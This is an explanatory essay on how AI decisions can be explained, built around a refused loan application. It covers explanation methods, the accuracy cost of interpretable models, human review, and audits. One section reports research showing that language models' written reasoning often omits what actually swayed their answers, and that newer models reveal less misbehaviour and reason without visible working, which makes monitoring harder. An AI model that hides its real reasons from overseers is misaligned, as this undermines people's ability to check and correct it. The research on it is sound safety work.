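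Even when everyone is honest, how well a decision can be explained depends on access to the model. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, distinguish between a developer who explains their own model and an outsider who has to explain someone else's. The outsider may not know what data the model was trained on or even which factors it uses. They may be able to submit new cases or may have only a list of past decisions. With only the list, the bank couldn't have filled in the four scores in the loan case unless similar people happened to have applied. A bank that buys its scores from a supplier could fix this by insisting on the right to submit test applications, so if it lacks an explanation because it didn't, the cause is the contract rather than the technology.

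### Pictures are harder to explain than forms

A patient cannot interpret the value of a single pixel the way an applicant can interpret "high debt". For images, LIME therefore divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out some of them and measures how the output changes. It then highlights the patches that influenced the output most.

Highlighting the parts of an input that influenced an output can be enough to expose a serious mistake. Pedreschi and colleagues retell a well-known example in which a system meant to tell wolves from huskies was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. Highlighting the snow makes the problem obvious.

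An explanation that highlights part of an image is less informative when it highlights the right part. If a system classifies a mole as benign and the explanation highlights the mole, the doctor learns that the system based its answer on the mole, but not whether it relied on the colour, the border or the size. Some influences have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photo "retro" because of its sepia tone, which no selection of patches can explain.

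Counterfactuals are also weaker for image classifiers. The smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often a set of tiny adjustments that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues point out that the altered image is technically a counterfactual but isn't quite like any real photograph. They concluded in 2017 that researchers needed a better account of what real images look like before relying on counterfactuals for them. A patient wouldn't learn much from seeing two apparently identical images of a mole, one labelled benign and the other malignant.

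### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also try to follow the computation itself. They look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable concepts, map how one pattern influences the next, and then suppress or replace a pattern to see if the output changes as the map predicts. This last step tests whether the pattern caused the output or only accompanied it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the model internally represented Texas before it produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is an output explanation in the full sense because it identifies an internal step and shows that a particular answer depended on it.

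But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation. The prompts were also short. A long credit file would give researchers far more to trace, and the applicant would need someone to explain the result.

Tracing is not yet a routine way to explain outputs. Instead, people who oversee AI agents typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A critical commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *astra is hard to monitor*, describes the company as relying on written reasoning without a promising backup, though it is trying to develop one.

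### Can a language model explain itself?

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent reply, which appears to solve the problem. Many models also generate written reasoning before their answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the bank's language model processes an application and rates the applicant a poor risk, it will readily generate an explanation that cites their debt.

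But the model generates this explanation in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

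To measure how often this happens, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, almost certainly because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, the reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer.

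These hints were artificial, and the models are now old. Researchers have since widened the tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests. In one, stored information about a user can sway a model's advice, and in another, a suggestion encourages a wrong moral judgement. A second model reads the first model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and tries to predict how the first model behaved.

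Newer models haven't necessarily improved. In documentation quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The tests covered misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often ordinary explanations fail. Still, a model whose written reasoning reveals less about why it broke a rule is not a promising source of reasons for a loan refusal.

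*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that a reader might want from a model's reasoning. The two that matter most for explanations are process (what steps the model took) and influence (why it gave that answer). The bank's model might calculate the applicant's debt-to-income ratio correctly and show the steps it really took. A loan officer who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, but the applicant's address might still have tipped the result to "poor risk" without appearing anywhere in the reasoning.

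Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it, although, as that paper's title indicates, even then it isn't guaranteed to be reliable. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

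The 40-minute figure for mathematics problems doesn't apply directly to loan applications, which are a different task. But weighing an applicant's debt and job is not obviously harder than solving a competition problem. A model that can solve such a problem without writing anything down may well be able to decide on "poor risk" before it starts writing its reasons.

The trend seems likely to continue. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, linked part of this to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without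 writing their reasoning down. Later training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

Wang and colleagues rightly call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much the reasoning reveals. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the link between controlling the reasoning and hiding an influence varied with the task and the test. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning when told to doesn't necessarily do so unprompted.

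Training can also damage the reasoning more directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes some of the loss of monitorability to rewards that fail to capture what the developers wanted. It also lists other suspected causes, including pressure from monitors that read the reasoning and cases where the reasoning accidentally affects a model's grade. If a bank trains a model to write refusal letters and rewards explanations that customers accept, the model will learn to write those, and they may be less accurate.

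Written reasoning is still useful. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's earlier work on these tests, reported that reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at what a model does. If a model writes that it marked an applicant down for their address, the bank should investigate. But a model not mentioning the address is much weaker evidence that the address didn't matter.

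The bank would do better to test the language model in the same way as the network. Since the answers may vary from run to run, it could run the application 100 times with the real address and 100 times with a different one. If the model's output was "poor risk" 70 times with the real address and 30 times with the other, the address mattered, whatever reasons the output included. This test doesn't show how the model combined everything in the file, and the staff have to think of testing the address. But the applicant would learn whether the address affected their own result.

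### What can be explained at the end of 2026

| Type of model | What the organisation can usually provide | What it usually can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, such as a loan network | Tested counterfactuals; SHAP or LIME figures with a stated baseline and settings | One correct division of the score among factors that interact |
| Image, such as mole software | The areas that influenced the output | Which visible property of those areas mattered, or a reliable counterfactual |
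| Language | Stated reasons; tests of whether a particular detail changed the answer | Assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones; a full trace of a long answer |

For tabular models, "explanation is not possible" is rarely true. The rule in the EU guidelines covers why a model produced an output and which combination of factors contributed to it. Four runs of the network were enough to answer that for debt and time in the job, although the compliance officer was right that no method gives a single correct account of how the network arrived at 0.30. A real form has many more entries, so the answer would be less complete, but a bank could still find and test a few changes that would have led to approval. It should have to show that it tried this before offering the applicant an audit report instead.

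The claim is more believable for an image classifier, where a clinic may be able to show the patient only which part of the picture mattered. A language model, by contrast, can always generate an explanation, but that explanation may be false. An organisation that hasn't tested it should treat the output as unexplained.

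## What explainability costs in accuracy

The bank could use an interpretable model instead of explaining its network afterwards, but that model might make more mistakes. This was the compliance officer's reason for keeping the network.

The cost is the gap in error between the best model for a task and the best interpretable one:

accuracy gap = error of the best interpretable model − error of the best model of any kind

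A fair comparison tests both models on the same cases, none of which were used to train either model. The bank's scorecard misjudged 10% of applicants and its network misjudged 8%, an apparent gap of 2 percentage points. But the bank compared its new network with an existing scorecard. If its staff spent six months on the network and no time on the scorecard, that difference in effort may explain some of the gap. A better interpretable model might misjudge only 9% or 8% of applicants, which would make the compliance officer's argument much weaker.

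Post hoc methods don't reduce accuracy. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a surrogate model leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged, though the surrogate may not represent the original faithfully.

### Is there usually a trade-off?

The EU experts' trade-off procedure assumes that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which suggests that this trade-off is inherent.

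In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about tabular data and outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly. Predicting loan repayment involves both.

The experts' "may" and Rudin's "not necessarily" are compatible, so both could be right. They differ more on what the bank should do first. Under the guidelines, the bank can take the 2-point loss in accuracy as given and weigh it against the applicant's interest in an explanation, whereas Rudin thinks it should first try to eliminate the loss.

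Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but think that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones, including in medicine. They would rather people faced that tradeoff openly.

The standard example for both sides is a 1990s project in which US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the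 data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

The researchers chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what similar mistakes the network had learned. Testing the network on more patients wouldn't have helped much, since those patients had received the same intensive care. The network's score of 0.86 measured how well it predicted deaths under existing treatment, which wasn't quite what the hospitals needed to know.

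Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model, which has a separate curve for each factor, such as age, and adds up the values read off the curves. Theirs also included some pairs of factors. It reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than the 0.85 of a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. Doctors could also see the asthma effect on its own graph and remove it. Caruana and colleagues nevertheless open the paper by writing that often "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". Dziugaite and colleagues cite the paper as an example of that belief, but its results are better evidence for Rudin's position.

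### Why a simple model can be nearly as good

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

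R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that counts as "close". If the bank's best model has an error of 8% and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 9% or less. The old scorecard, which has an error of 10%, is in the set only if θ is at least 2 points.

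According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. This definition is useful, but under it, whether a trade-off exists depends on θ, the limit on how many extra mistakes a model can make and still count as accurate. The mathematics doesn't determine θ, so someone has to choose it.

A large Rashomon set makes a simple accurate model more likely. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why with geometry, treating each model as a point, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, then every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. A set with room for four such balls that don't overlap therefore contains at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate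 as the best.

The argument assumes that a simple model can always closely approximate a complex one. Rudin and colleagues think this is reasonable for tables of data, where a fairly shallow decision tree can often approximate a much more complicated one. The assumption is far less plausible for photographs.

Noise helps explain why the set is often large. Two applicants might fill in identical forms, and then one loses their job and stops repaying while the other keeps repaying. No model that uses only the forms can predict both outcomes correctly. A complicated model can memorise which past applicants defaulted, but the extra complexity won't help it predict whether the next one will. Semenova and colleagues found a related pattern in all 52 datasets they tried. As they allowed larger trees or more complicated formulas, the training error fell at first and then levelled off.

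Lending has provided one of the clearest tests of whether interpretable models are less accurate. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on credit histories for a competition in explaining black-box models that predict who will default. Rudin and colleagues report that the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on this data.

| Model | Type | Correct predictions |
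|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer neural network | Opaque | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees combined) | Opaque | 72.3% |
| Single decision tree with 7 end points | Interpretable | About 72% |
| Additive model with 11 factors | Interpretable | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Interpretable | 73.8% |

The results varied by about 2 points from one test set to another, so their ranking means little. The accuracy gap on this data is roughly zero. Finding the tree took 8.1 seconds.

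The models reached these similar scores in different ways. The boosted trees relied most on an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, while logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit the applicant was using. An applicant might therefore get a different explanation, and sometimes a different decision, from two equally accurate models. Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a lender can choose the model that is fairest or easiest to explain and lose almost no accuracy. The lender also needs a reason for its choice. If a model relies heavily on an outside risk estimate, for example, the explanation for a refusal depends partly on another score that may itself be unexplained.

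*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several standard methods on the data as an easy way to guess whether a simple model is worth looking for. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The bank's network and scorecard differ by 2 points, which is mildly discouraging, but two models are too few to tell.

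### When interpretability must cost accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues worked out when the cost arises, without having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged which models are interpretable. These are a subset of all the models, so the best of them can't be better than the best overall. But training has to pick a model from limited data, and it may not pick the best one. The error of the chosen model therefore has two parts:

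error = approximation error + estimation error

A model's error is the sum of approximation error, which is the error of the best model in its class, and estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a different model in that class. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error because there are fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. The restriction reduces accuracy only if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls.

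Suppose the best possible network would misclassify 6% of the bank's applicants and the best possible scorecard 9%. Their relative accuracy in practice would then depend on how many past loans the bank can train them on.

| Past loans | Network | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 6% + 5% = 11% | 9% + 1.5% = 10.5% |
| Moderate number | 6% + 2% = 8% | 9% + 1% = 10% |
| Very many | 6% + almost 0 | 9% + almost 0 |

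With few loans, the scorecard is more accurate than the network. With very many, the estimation errors nearly vanish and the scorecard is about 3 points less accurate. Noise also brings the 6% and 9% error rates closer together. If almost all the mistakes come from events that nobody could have predicted, the best scorecard is about as accurate as the best network, however much data the bank has.

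A good interpretable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "refuse if A and B, or if C and D, or if E". Finding an accurate rule of this form can take an impractically long time, even when a longer, less readable formula that makes the same predictions is easy to find. Modern search methods do well on many real datasets, including FICO's, so this example describes the worst case. Still, a bank's failure to find a good scorecard doesn't prove that none exists.

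### The evidence from benchmarks

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), compared opaque and interpretable models on two public policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing and predicting which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. The best opaque model beat the best interpretable one by only about a percentage point on each problem, with 89% of predictions correct against 88%.

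For housing, the gap was wider on a measure closer to how an agency would use the model. This measure was the share of the model's top quarter that was correct, on the assumption that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. The best opaque model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%. For the students, both scored 77%. A bank that lends only to its highest-scoring applicants should therefore measure errors among those applicants as well as overall.

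Larger comparisons have mostly found small gaps. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and gave no clear verdict on most of the rest. Doohan and colleagues' own analysis of the reported scores found no consistent winner, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more factors, as Dziugaite's theory would suggest.

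However, most of those networks were small. Where the papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The review is good evidence of what researchers in fields such as ecology and medicine have used, but weaker evidence about the best models of 2026.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides a more current comparison. It includes TabICLv2, a large neural network already trained to make predictions from tables. TabICLv2 reads the past cases along with the new one and needs no further training. The comparison also includes CatBoost, an older opaque method that combines many decision trees, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the kind Caruana used.

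| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 (opaque) | CatBoost (opaque) | EBM (interpretable) | Logistic regression (interpretable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM loses at most 2 points to CatBoost and is very slightly ahead on one benchmark, which is close to what Rudin would predict. It loses between 1.4 and 5.1 points to TabICLv2, with an average of about 3.5 across the 386 comparisons. New opaque models have widened a gap that had almost closed. The choice of interpretable model matters even more, since logistic regression trails TabICLv2 by 6 to 11 points. A company that compared its network only with logistic regression would greatly overstate how much accuracy it would lose by using an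 interpretable model.

These averages probably mix noisy problems like lending with ones that have clear right answers, so the accuracy gap for a particular bank could be smaller or larger. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited the training data to 1,600 cases per dataset, far fewer than a large bank would have.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method narrows the gap to 1.1 points on average. It starts with one weighted sum for everybody, then adjusts the weights for each new applicant using up to 400 similar past cases. The contributions add up exactly to the applicant's score. But TabICLv2 determines which past cases count as similar and supplies the predictions that the weights have to match. The bank might tell one applicant that high debt lowered their score by 0.20 and another that the same debt lowered theirs by 0.12, and be unable to say why the weights differed. Eisenberg and colleagues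 acknowledge that the contributions don't cover this step. They describe the method as interpretable by design, but a person couldn't follow every step from application to score.

A similar doubt applies to *XNNTab* (2025), which presents a neural network as fully interpretable. On one of its seven datasets, the network scored 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.638 for boosted trees, 0.448 for a decision tree and 0.224 for logistic regression. The gap between boosted trees and the best interpretable model on that dataset is therefore 0.004 if one accepts that a person can follow the network, and 0.190 otherwise.

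Anyone who wants to know the gap for their own task will have to measure it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repaying or defaulting, it found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict the best method from the features of the data. The bank would have to try several, and the methods that search most extensively for a short model take much longer to train. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving up through additive models and measuring the gain at each step. These measurements would also show the auditor how much accuracy the bank gained by using the network.

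### Images, text and general-purpose models

The accuracy gap between explainable and opaque models is large when the input is an image or text. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a model that gives each pixel a weight gets about 40% right, while the best neural networks get more than 99%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate these fields. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to limit what a complicated model can learn.

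*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a more optimistic account of image classification. It describes networks that classify an image by comparing it with stored cases, and reports that they were as accurate as ordinary networks. A dermatologist might find it useful to see that the software matched a mole to three earlier melanomas. But a network still computes the similarity, so the dermatologist can't always tell which feature of the mole led to the match, as with highlighted images.

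Measuring an accuracy gap makes little sense for general-purpose language models, because no interpretable model can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. An organisation can still avoid using them for the part of a task that needs explaining. A bank, for example, could have a language model read a loan applicant's payslips and bank statements and enter the income and debt on a form, which the loan officer can check. A scorecard could then produce the score. The bank would lose some accuracy if the documents contained useful information that the form had no space for, but it could explain a refusal.

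### Counting the errors that remain after review

The comparison so far has been between models used without human review. When a person reviews each output, applicants are affected by the wrong decisions that remain after the review, and a less accurate model can leave fewer of them.

Suppose the bank's loan officers review every decision. They can't see why the network gave a score, so they catch only 10% of its errors, and its error rate falls from 8% to 8% × 0.9 = 7.2%. With the scorecard, they can see which factors lowered a score and notice when one makes no sense, so they catch 30% of the errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 10% × 0.7 = 7.0%. After review, the scorecard leads to slightly fewer wrong decisions than the network, although it is less accurate on its own.

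The catch rate at which the two are equal is

c = 1 − (8% × 0.9) / 10% = 28%

If the loan officers catch more than 28% of the scorecard's errors, the bank should prefer the scorecard on accuracy alone. If they catch fewer, the network is more accurate, and the bank has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for an explanation.

This leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they overturn correct outputs. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, then

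final error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Correct outputs are much more common than errors, so even a small w matters. If w is 1% for both models, 1,000 applications would turn out as follows.

| | Network | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 80 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 8 | 30 |
| Correct outputs that they overturn | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 81 | 79 |

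Reviewing the network's decisions has made them slightly worse, because the officers introduced more errors than they corrected. The scorecard keeps its small lead. But if its explanations lead the officers to intervene more and overturn 2% of its correct outputs instead of 1%, they introduce 18 errors and the scorecard ends up with 88 wrong decisions. A bank would have to measure both c and w, ideally by having its officers review past applications with known outcomes.

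### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The calculation assumes that explanations triple the catch rate. Most experiments have found nothing like this.

The closest test is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), which reports a series of experiments where about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the result. Participants who saw a simple calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict. But those who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the details distracted them.

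Bell and colleagues found something similar when they tested understanding among 336 people who worked in education or property. Each participant saw one opaque model and one interpretable one, and had to predict a model's output and identify its most important factor. They did about equally well with both kinds of model, but found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the factor at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true. The study is weaker evidence about review, because it tested whether people understood a model rather than whether they caught its errors, and because some participants misread the second task. Still, it suggests that a model can be interpretable to its developers without helping the people who use it.

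Post hoc explanations haven't done much better. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw pictures showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, even though some of the pictures highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

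Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. On difficult mazes, participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation let them verify it quickly. On easy ones, explanations made little difference. The explanation "debt: 20,000 euros" helps a loan officer, who can check it against the file, but "debt: −0.20" is harder to use because the officer has no way to know whether 0.20 is too much.

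On this evidence, the bank shouldn't assume its officers would reach the 28% they need. They might get closer if the bank trained them, or showed them the facts behind a score rather than the points. But for now, the scorecard is easier to justify by how applicants can use an explanation than by how reviewers can.

### What the public prefers

In 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered how to choose between accuracy and explanation in AI systems, and van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. The 18 members of each jury spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they compared more accurate systems that were harder to explain with less accurate ones that were easier to explain.

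The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical cases, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. In the other two, choosing job applicants to interview and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. They wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their chances next time, and staff to be able to find and correct bias, and both reasons also apply when a loan is refused.

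Nussberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. Participants liked interpretable AI in general, and considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when interpretability reduced accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. This is in tension with the EU rule, which calls for the most explanation where an error would have the most serious consequences, because following the public's preferences might leave those systems with the least explanation.

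In a 2021 Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, by contrast, about 1,000 people chose between descriptions of hospital AI systems that varied in several respects. They cared most that a doctor should keep final responsibility, then whether the system could explain its decisions, and less about accuracy than either of these.

Differences in wording and setting probably explain some of the disagreement. The jurors had five days to think about what an explanation is for, while survey participants had a few minutes. People also answered as members of the public, and an applicant who had just been refused might care more about the reasons.

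All three studies described accuracy as a property of the system. Someone who chooses the more accurate system presumably wants fewer wrong decisions, but with human reviewers the bank's network and scorecard differ by only 2 wrong decisions in 1,000, and either could have fewer. The bank would get a more useful answer by giving people those figures and asking how many extra mistakes they would accept to get an explanation.

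## What traceability, audit and disclosure can and cannot replace

Under the EU guidelines, a bank that can't explain why its model produced an output of 0.30 may offer traceability, auditability and open communication instead. All three are useful, but they mostly answer questions from auditors, courts and loan officers, which usually differ from the refused applicant's question.

### Traceability: what happened to the application

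A bank with good traceability can look up where the training data came from, what the developers did to it, and which version of the model was running on a given day. It can also look up each application in a decision log, which records the inputs, the model version, the score and what the bank then did.

People can use these records to establish facts that they could otherwise only assert. If the applicant paid off a debt in March and the log for April still includes it, the bank made a mistake. An auditor can load the same version of the network, enter the same details and check that it reproduces the score of 0.30. A court can find out whether the bank was using a version it had promised to withdraw. But even a perfect log does not show why those details led to a score of 0.30.

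When a hiring tool is opaque, auditors have to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs afterwards. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what AI agents claim, sets a high standard for such logs. It would have the system record what it claimed about each candidate and which source it relied on. A rejected candidate or an auditor needs this information to contest a decision. Similarly, a bank that followed the proposal might record that an applicant owed 20,000 euros according to a particular credit report, and the applicant could then dispute the report.

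The records are often split among several parties. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain after something goes wrong. A model's owner typically has its weights, training data and development history. A company that uses someone else's model typically has the logs and settings but neither the weights nor the training data. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs, and depends on the model's holder for anything more. So a bank that buys its scores from a supplier can look up what it sent and received, but might never learn that the supplier trained the model on loans from another country.

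Records also go out of date. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reviews system cards, documents that describe an AI system and its safeguards, and finds that few of them track failures, fixes and drift (changes in how a model performs over time). Most focus on the model and omit what surrounds it, including how long logs are kept.

Some organisations don't know which AI systems they have. In 2026, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, followed up on an earlier review of AI in New York City's agencies. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. It also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns. A resident who suspected that an algorithm had affected a decision about them might have had trouble confirming that the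 agency used one.

### Audits: how often the system is wrong, and for whom

An auditor measures how often the system is wrong across many cases and whether it treats some groups worse than others. A company's own staff usually have the most access but the least independence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees everything, since outsiders often notice behaviour in real use that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

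*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access to the most advanced AI systems. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activity inside the network, and gray-box access falls in between. Access to source code, training data and the company's own test results is separate from these levels. Outside auditors often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to grant it. In November 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* still described AI companies as reluctant to grant access, and argued that the debate had neglected how much data and computing power auditors need.

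An auditor with only black-box access can learn a lot about a loan network by submitting thousands of applications. The audit is often limited more by data than by access. At an error rate of 4%, we would expect 2 wrongful refusals in a group of 50 creditworthy applicants, but chance alone would produce 4 or more about one time in seven. Finding 4 is therefore weak evidence that the network is worse for this group, even though it is twice the expected number.

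### A clean audit and 200 wrongful refusals

Suppose 5,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank in a year, and the auditor compares two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Error rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The auditor correctly reports no disparity between the groups. But the bank has still wrongly refused 200 people, and nobody can tell from the audit who they are.

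Even the 4% would be hard to establish, since refused applicants never get to repay. The bank could test this by lending to some of them at random. If it refused 1,000 people, including the 200, and then lent to 50 of them, about 10 would repay. The bank would learn that roughly one refusal in five was a mistake, but not which of the other 950 refusals were. An applicant who read this in the audit report would have a good reason to ask for a review, but couldn't point to any specific error in their own case.

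Suppose the network wrongly refuses 12% of group B instead of 4%, which is 240 people. The bank sends each of them a letter that accurately gives their debt as the reason. None of them could tell from their own letter that creditworthy people in group B were three times as likely to be refused, but an auditor with the right data would see it almost immediately. If the bank then brought the rate down to 4%, it would spare 160 people a year a wrongful refusal, including people who would never have complained. This is the best argument for audits, and it applies just as much to a bank that explains every score, since neither explanations nor audits can replace the other.

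### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of this kind since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates or consider staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

The main measure is the impact ratio:

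impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require any particular result.

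Two groups can have very different error rates even when the ratio is above 0.8. If the bank approved 96% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 80% in group B, the ratio would be 0.83, but creditworthy applicants in group B would be refused five times as often. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability. The first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit limited to race and sex could have missed that bias.

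Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

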